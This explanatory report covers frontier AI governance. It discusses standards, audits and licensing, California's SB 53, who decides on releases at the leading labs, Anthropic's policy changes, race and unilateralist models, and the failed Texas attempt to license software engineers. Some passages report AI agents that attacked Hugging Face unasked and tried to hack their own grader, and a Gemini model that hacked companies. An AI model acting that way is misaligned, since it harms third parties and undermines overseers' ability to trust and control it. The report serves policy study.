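# Governance of frontier AI development: standards, licensing and professional certification

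## What standards, audits, certificates and licences are

Frontier AI governance is the set of norms, standards, laws and institutions that affect how companies build and release the most capable AI models. The field is young; governments held their first summit on AI safety in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models that same year. Political support for licensing then faded, but partly returned during 2026 as models grew more capable. Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as medicine, banking and electrical goods, where "certified" and "licensed" have quite different legal consequences.

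### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. This definition follows *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a set of voluntary commitments that 16 organisations made in May 2024. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models.

A definition based on capability stays current as the technology improves, but a company cannot apply it until it has a model to compare with everyone else's. Lawmakers have mostly based their definitions on the computing power used in training instead. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers,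 those with revenues above $500 million a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, for models that pose "systemic risks".

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. They also ask whether developers should count a training run twice if it crashes and restarts, and whether they should count the computing used to generate artificial training data. California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

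The group is small on any definition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the American total at five to ten firms. China also has leading companies, but its top six together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

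Cost does much to keep the number low. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Both companies rent most of this hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so a newcomer needs very large contracts even if it builds no data centres itself.

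The price of a single training run, the figure people quote most often, understates the barrier. Poleg charts estimates in *The price of the frontier* that put the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. But Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

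The same finding suggests a weakness in the barrier, because a company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the experimenting. Denain and Wu estimate that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over roughly a year each, but with only three companies to compare, they draw no firm conclusion about how much a company saves by catching up. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. High costs therefore keep the number of leading companies small, but they don't keep a given capability exclusive to those companies for long, so a rule that binds only today's leaders will soon miss companies that can do what the leaders did last year.

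### From norm to licence

The instruments that could bind these companies differ in who sets the rule, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone refuses to comply or the checker refuses to approve.

| Instrument | Everyday example | Who sets the rule | Who checks | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Queuing in a shop | Custom | The other customers | Disapproval |
| Technical standard | Pressure rating for a water pipe | A recognised standards body | The maker, the buyer or a laboratory | Buyers may go elsewhere; the pipe stays legal unless a law or contract requires the standard |
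| Audit | Yearly check of a charity's accounts | Whoever requires the audit, usually by reference to accounting rules | An outside accountant | A bad report, on which others may act |
| Certification | ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator | The US Environmental Protection Agency | An independent certifier | The refrigerator goes on sale without the label |
| Filing | A building contractor's registration | A state government | An official who receives the form | No lawful work until the contractor registers |
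| Licence | Driving licence | The state | An examiner, and later the police | Driving is an offence |

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that no authority enforces, even when it is written down. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, in which each company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below set thresholds. The companies choose those thresholds themselves, and the text contains no penalty for ignoring them.

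A technical standard is a written specification that a recognised body has agreed, usually by consensus. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, even if a manufacturer has a better idea. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards because they leave room for innovation. They also warn that a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord does not cover the heating element. A product can therefore meet a standard in full and still be dangerous.

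Performance standards also need an agreed test, which AI often lacks. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a chain from laws through standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools to certification. A legislature can require that a system be fair, and a standards body can define fairness, but a certificate of fairness means little without an agreed way to measure it.

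An audit is a check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it is external if an outside party does it. Auditors work mainly from records and statements, whereas a testing laboratory measures the product itself. An auditor could therefore confirm that an AI developer ran every test in its safety framework without learning whether those tests were any good.

Certification is a written statement by a recognised body that a person, organisation or product meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps use the word only for statements by an independent party. They call a manufacturer's statement that its own product meets a standard a supplier's declaration of conformity, and consider it suitable mainly where a failure would do little harm or where penalties and recalls can deal with failures. A frontier developer's own report that its model is safe enough to release resembles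 such a declaration, but the stakes could be much higher.

People often misunderstand who issues certificates and what they cover. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate firms issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies vouch for those firms' competence, although accreditation is not compulsory. ISO 9001, a widely used quality standard, sets requirements for a company's management system, not its products, as IAF and ISO point out in a joint statement (the IAF was the international forum of accreditation bodies). ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent for AI, is also a management-system standard.

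Filing means giving an authority the required documents and test results and receiving a registration number. China's filing system for AI resembles ordinary registration but requires more. In the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US states, registration requires only a name, an address and a description of services, with no proof of training.

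A licence is permission from an authority to do something that would be unlawful without it, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it. Someone who loses a licence has to stop working, whereas losing a state certification only takes away a title. Official labels don't reliably show which of the two a credential is. US states commonly speak of "certified nurse aides", but the National Governors Association counts the credential as a licence because nobody may do that job in a federally regulated nursing home without it. Documents created by AI bills can be classified the same way, by whether the activity is unlawful without them, whatever the bills' sponsors call them.

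Credentials in computing have so far been voluntary. Torpey (2016), in *Will I need a license or certification for my job?*, reports US labour statistics showing that about 22 percent of all employed people held a licence in 2015, while nearly 9 percent of people in computer and mathematical jobs held a certification but no licence.

### Licences for people, companies, products and assessors

An authority can license a person, a company, a product or an assessor, and that choice determines who has to stop the licensed activity when it withdraws the licence.

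Doctors are the standard example of licensed professionals. In 1889, the US Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to require a medical licence. If a state board strikes off a surgeon, the surgeon has to stop operating, but the hospital can stay open. A professional licence normally comes with training, an examination and discipline by the board. Nebraska's criteria for licensing an occupation include serious potential harm to the public, a clearly definable scope of practice, and practitioners who are "highly independent" and hard to supervise closely. The harm criterion fits frontier AI easily enough, but the independence criterion fits less well because engineers at a frontier developer work in large teams under managers who can overrule them.

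A bank holds its licence as a company, and if it loses the licence, the whole company must stop banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI law to regulate whole companies too, though they argue only about which companies it should cover and take no position on whether it should require a licence. Their model is American regulation of finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. The rules would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on research or computing. They note that some hazards, such as sabotage by an insider, come from the company rather than from any particular model. The argument is good, and better than the case for counting operations. Its weakness is that a company following the leaders may reach a dangerous capability while spending too little to fall under the rules.

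With aircraft, the authority approves a type. Every aeroplane of that design then depends on the approval, and if the authority suspends it, the whole fleet can be grounded. (The document is called a "type certificate", but it works as a licence.) This approach suits AI models less well because their abilities can change after approval. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new software, or give it more computing time per question, which reliably improves the answers on many tasks.

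The last possibility is to license the assessor, as governments do with audit firms. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories to test products for use at work, and audits the laboratories. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio transmitters and requires them to keep checking samples once the products are on the market. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create similar licensed assessors for AI, called independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, welcomed the government's power under the bill to revoke a licence when an assessor's work proves unreliable. An assessor that lost its licence could no longer do this work, and the AI company would need a new one, but the revocation would not in itself take any model off the market.

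### Training, internal deployment and public release

Controls can apply to a model at three points: when a developer trains it, when the developer uses it internally, and when outsiders get access. California's SB 53 distinguishes these points in its definitions, but doesn't require permission at any of them.

Under the Californian law, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. At that point an authority could examine the plan, the computing budget and the data centre's security, but not the finished model, which does not exist yet. Requiring a permit to train would be the surest way to prevent a dangerous model, but officials would have to decide with the least evidence.

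Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access for outside evaluators, so the duties that come with release do not apply to internal use. The law separately requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

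Most existing duties apply around the time of public release, when there is a model to test. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report no later than the day of release. A federal executive order of June 2026 invited developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Checks at this stage come late, because the model already exists, thieves may already want it, and the company's own staff may have been using it for some time. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no authority can recall the copies.

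### The position in December 2026

Frontier AI is subject to norms, voluntary standards and a growing set of disclosure duties, but few licensing requirements. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027. Both leave outside evaluation optional, while Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November. The EU has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its authorities gained significant enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026). China requires a filing before public release, which is the closest thing to a standing licensing requirement. The US federal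 government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, although in June 2026 it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, then rescinded the controls at the end of the month, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. No law in the United States or the EU makes a licence for the engineer, company, model or assessor a condition of frontier development. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would license assessors and, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections and propose a regulator to enforce them, but the announcement included no draft law, start date or threshold for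 which companies would be covered, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

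## Decisions taken by a few people at the leading companies

Without a licensing requirement, the company that builds a model usually decides whether to train, use or release it. At each of the leading companies, a handful of people can make that decision.

### Who has the last word

| Company | Chief executive | Who can replace the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | A board that a nonprofit foundation appoints |
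| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board; a trust has the right to elect most of its members |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Google and its parent company Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent, since he holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) | Elon Musk | Nobody without his consent, for the same reason |

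OpenAI restructured in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its nonprofit foundation appoints and can dismiss the directors, and the foundation's safety and security committee can stop a release. Most of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this check.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can shape the board but have little say over individual models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust, which both need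 to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the same risk anyway. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

At Meta and xAI, the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder. Boards usually step in when owners lose confidence in a manager, which can't happen at these two companies.

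### The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so and owed no duty to investors. They gave no further explanation, even to Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company.

Over the weekend Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. By the night of 21 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March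 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, although people often cite it as a failed attempt to put safety before profit. The episode is better evidence that a board with every formal right to overrule a chief executive can still lose within five days if the staff and the main supplier of computing side with the chief executive.

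### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the model for many other companies' safety frameworks, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, omits that promise. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

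Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the new version. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models arrived before they finished. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards the old policy would have required were also more than any single company could implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from national security agencies.

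The old promise had never been unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the commitment was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the regular public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept. That judgement of the text seems right, but it implies that the industry's best-known safety commitment lasted only as long as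 the company's leaders found it practical.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The policy contains no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

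Much therefore depends on the definition of "highly capable". A model meets it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The policy instead compares progress with the pace before AI contributed much to the research. But the two measures are close enough that Anthropic's reading of the definition could determine whether its promise to delay applies.

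### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public. In the company's tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

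The company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model from general release. Its leaders judged that such a release would be unwise and gave up the sales it would have brought. This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer voluntarily holding back a finished model.

The same decision let a private company decide who could defend themselves first. Banks and software firms outside the group had to wait and had nobody to appeal to. The benefit of this kind of restraint is also temporary. Open-weight models follow closed ones so closely that defenders probably had a head start of months. In June, the US government restricted two later Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, so the decision was no longer the company's.

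### Amodei's call for slower development, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet.

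Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Limits on speed are harder to arrange, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

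Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within days. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, Hassabis said that his essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports. But Musk qualified his agreement, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this could keep using ever stronger models internally, where Amodei saw the danger of AI speeding up its own development.

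President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he later wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an emergency law would hand the race to China. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold the country back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

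David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that if the companies' unreleased models were so frightening, they should go ahead and slow down, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Over the next few months, two companies did delay work on their own, which partly supported his point. OpenAI stopped the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using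 a new model to help improve future ones.

Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day. One company can evidently withstand a six-week delay, but we can't tell from this whether it could withstand a delay of a year, which is roughly the least that Amodei hoped a slowdown would gain.

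In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race risks disaster but objects to letting the industry regulate it. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. A general slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead at the time, so outsiders have a reason to want someone else to set the terms, even if Amodei is sincere.

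### The November statement against Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI, also signed.

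The organisers' main charge is that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, even though it warns that such AI could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which lends the charge some support. The organisers also object to the February change of policy, which nobody disputes, and accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

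Amodei (2026) addressed the central charge twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the training delay. He denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He wants the company to show that careful practices are possible, so that recruits and customers press its rivals to adopt them. He admits "a real tension", because a company at the front sets a stronger example but also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy draws other companies into both races, towards better safety practices and towards superintelligence, and that this is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. The reply is strong because Amodei himself says that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place.

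### Why the number of deciders matters

Suppose several well-meaning companies could each release a harmful model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed such situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Each party estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and acts if it expects more good. Because one release is enough to do the damage, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic party's estimate.

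Let p be the chance that a developer misjudges the harmful release as safe and goes ahead. If n developers judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for p = 0.1. In the middle column, all the developers share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

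| Developers | Independent judgements | Shared judgement half of the time | Always one shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

With ten independent developers, each would need an error rate of about 0.01 to bring the total risk back to 0.10. Real developers fall between the outer columns because they hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same tests.

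Correlated judgement lowers the chance that one company releases while the others hold back, but it doesn't make their shared judgement any better. If every company relies on the same faulty test, they will all release. Sharing information can do more, because a company that learns of a danger its rival has found is less likely to make the mistake, which lowers p. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that parties pool their evidence and reasoning before acting. Where they can't, a party that is alone in favour of acting should treat the others' restraint as evidence against it, or defer to a vote or an agreed authority. For frontier AI, this supports an outside body that collects safety findings from every company and has the final say on releases that any of them considers dangerous.

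### Caution in a race

The unilateralist's curse arises even when nobody is competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds competition in a mathematical model where n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

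If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams does best by choosing a safety level s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 percent.

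Information can increase the risk. When each team knows its own capability, the risk under full enmity rises from 50 to 67 percent with two teams and from 80 to 83 percent with five. Teams that know they are weak gamble by cutting precautions, which puts pressure on the strong ones. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can maintain a safety level of only its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a team with a narrow lead can take few precautions.

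This last result closely resembles Anthropic's current policy. The company promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but withdraws the promise when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The result also explains why Amodei considers six weeks a sacrifice.

The numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one decisive winner, a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and no regulator. Their conclusion about extra teams also has exceptions. If enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability, an additional team can reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is likely to be capable enough to win without skimping on safety. When skill matters more than risk-taking (a large μ), all teams can be more cautious.

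A government could remove much of the pressure by setting a minimum level of safety for every competitor, since no team could then gain by going below it. The rule would have to cover all serious competitors, including foreign ones, or the careful companies would fall behind. Outside evaluators should be careful about what they tell companies about their rivals, because confirming that a rival takes its precautions seriously may calm a race, while revealing the rival's progress may intensify it.

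### The danger of too few

These models leave out most of what people fear about concentrated power, so they are not enough to show that having only one frontier developer would be safest, though taken alone they might suggest it.

Both models cover a single decision, but a company makes many. A sole developer with an independent 10 percent chance of error in each decision has a 65 percent chance of at least one harmful release over ten decisions. The chance is the same for ten such developers making one decision each. If the sole developer's errors come from a fixed blind spot, it will repeat them, and no competitor will have tried a different approach.

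Outsiders also catch mistakes that companies miss or keep quiet about. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries, according to KTVU. Employees can also act as a check, but mainly when they can work elsewhere. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If there were only one developer, its staff would have no comparable offer.

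Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone means well, but a chief executive with exclusive control of a model that can do the work of thousands of researchers or hackers might not. The executive could use the model inside the company without releasing anything. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models restrict what their own employees can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow it. Misuse would not require bad intentions. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

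This argument is at least as strong as the case for fewer developers. It is probably stronger for the most capable models, because if one of several companies releases a harmful model, the others can still respond. Separating the power to release a model from the power to stop a company can largely reconcile the two arguments, since the unilateralist's curse grows with the number of people who can release a model alone, while protection against abuse depends on how many others can find out what a company is doing and halt it.

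Suppose five developers each misjudge a harmful type of model one time in ten, and a release also needs the consent of an outside reviewer who would miss the danger one time in five. If the reviewer judges that type of model once, independently of the companies, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41 percent to about 8 percent, even though the reviewer is less reliable than any of the developers. Adding more vetoes also blocks more safe models. If five reviewers each wrongly reject a safe model one time in ten, and any of them can block it, 41 percent of safe models will never reach the public. The reduction in risk also depends on the reviewer's independence. A reviewer who sees only the tests the company chose to run will tend to miss what the company missed, and in the worst case the risk returns to 41 percent.

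## The attempt to license software engineers in the United States

A licensed engineer, like an outside reviewer, could have the power to stop a release. In some kinds of engineering, the law requires a licensed engineer to sign the plans, and an engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can refuse. Texas extended this system to software in 1998, the closest American precedent for the recent proposals to license AI engineers.

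### How an engineering licence works

State governments license engineers in the United States. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, when fatal construction failures were in the news, and by the 1960s every state had one. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) describes the usual route. A candidate earns an engineering degree from an accredited programme and passes an examination in the fundamentals of engineering. The candidate then does four years of increasingly complex work, typically under a licensed engineer, and passes a second examination in the principles and practice of a particular field to become a professional engineer, or PE.

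The Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* follows this pattern and also requires references from at least three engineers who know the candidate. Each new PE obtains a personal seal, which must appear on any plan, specification or report the engineer issues for a project in the state. The seal makes one identifiable person answerable for the work of a large team. Designs for roads and buildings often go to a public agency for approval, and only the person who authorises the submission needs a licence, however many people worked on the design, as Knight and Leveson (2002) explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*

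State boards enforce the rules. Most of their members are engineers, usually appointed by the governor. When someone complains about a PE, the board investigates, offers a hearing and can impose a fine or take away the licence. Boards also tell each other about disciplinary cases, so a PE who loses a licence in one state may be unable to get one elsewhere. In most states, though, the licence does not name a speciality, so the system relies heavily on PEs to judge honestly whether they are competent to take on a job. The board can discipline them afterwards if they were not.

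### The industrial exemption

Many engineers never need a licence, because most states have an "industrial exemption" for people who work on their own employer's products. Musselman and colleagues counted only 14 states without one in 2011. Two national engineering bodies were then reviewing whether the exemptions left the public adequately protected, after a series of oil spills and mining disasters.

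In Texas, the exemption covers the research, development, design and production of a company's products. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers explained in *EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014) that neither a company's employees nor contract workers under its direct control need a licence for this work. An outside engineering firm doing the same work for the same company must register with the board, use licensed engineers and seal the final version.

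This makes some sense, because a family that hires someone to design a house can't easily judge the designer's competence, whereas a large manufacturer can. But the manufacturer uses that judgement to protect itself first, and the people who use its products or live near its factory have no say in whom it hires.

The exemption matters more for software than for bridges. A city that wants a bridge usually hires an engineering firm, which has to seal the plans. Companies write most software in-house and sell the finished product. Knight and Leveson found that individuals very rarely sell safety-critical software directly to the public, and concluded that virtually everyone who writes such software would be exempt. If the Texas rule applied to engineers at a frontier developer, nearly all of them would be exempt too.

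### Texas and the national examination

The Texas board recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline in June 1998. It told a panel from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, that its purpose was "to assure the public safety". It also asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, to help write an examination.

Both agreed, but the ACM soon changed its mind. In May 1999 its council declared licensing "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable, and the ACM stopped working on the examination. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it felt the committee had become too closely tied to licensing, according to White and Simons (2002) in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*.

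The council's central argument in *Not Now, Not Like This* was that nobody knew how to test whether a person would write programs that never endanger the public. It added that structural engineers have building codes to check a design against, while programmers had nothing similar. The second point is much stronger than the first. No examination guarantees that doctors or civil engineers will never harm anyone, and an engineering licence certifies only minimum competence. But even setting a minimum requires some agreement about what competent people know, and in 1999 people in the field were still arguing about that.

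Knight and Leveson, who chaired a later ACM task force, added practical objections. The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few programmers study. Examiners had moved to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to subjective grading, and the task force doubted that such questions could measure skill in building safe systems. A typical examination took three years to update. The task force also warned that licensed engineers would face malpractice suits, from which the courts had so far spared programmers, and that juries and insurers might decide what counted as good practice. However, being able to sue is one advantage of licensing for members of the public who are injured.

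Some people in computing disagreed. Some members of the ACM's first panel thought licensing was inevitable and wanted to help shape it, and some hoped it would push the field to mature. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, Parnas (2002) pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft and medical devices. He thought the usual reasons for licensing a profession now applied as much to software as to other fields.

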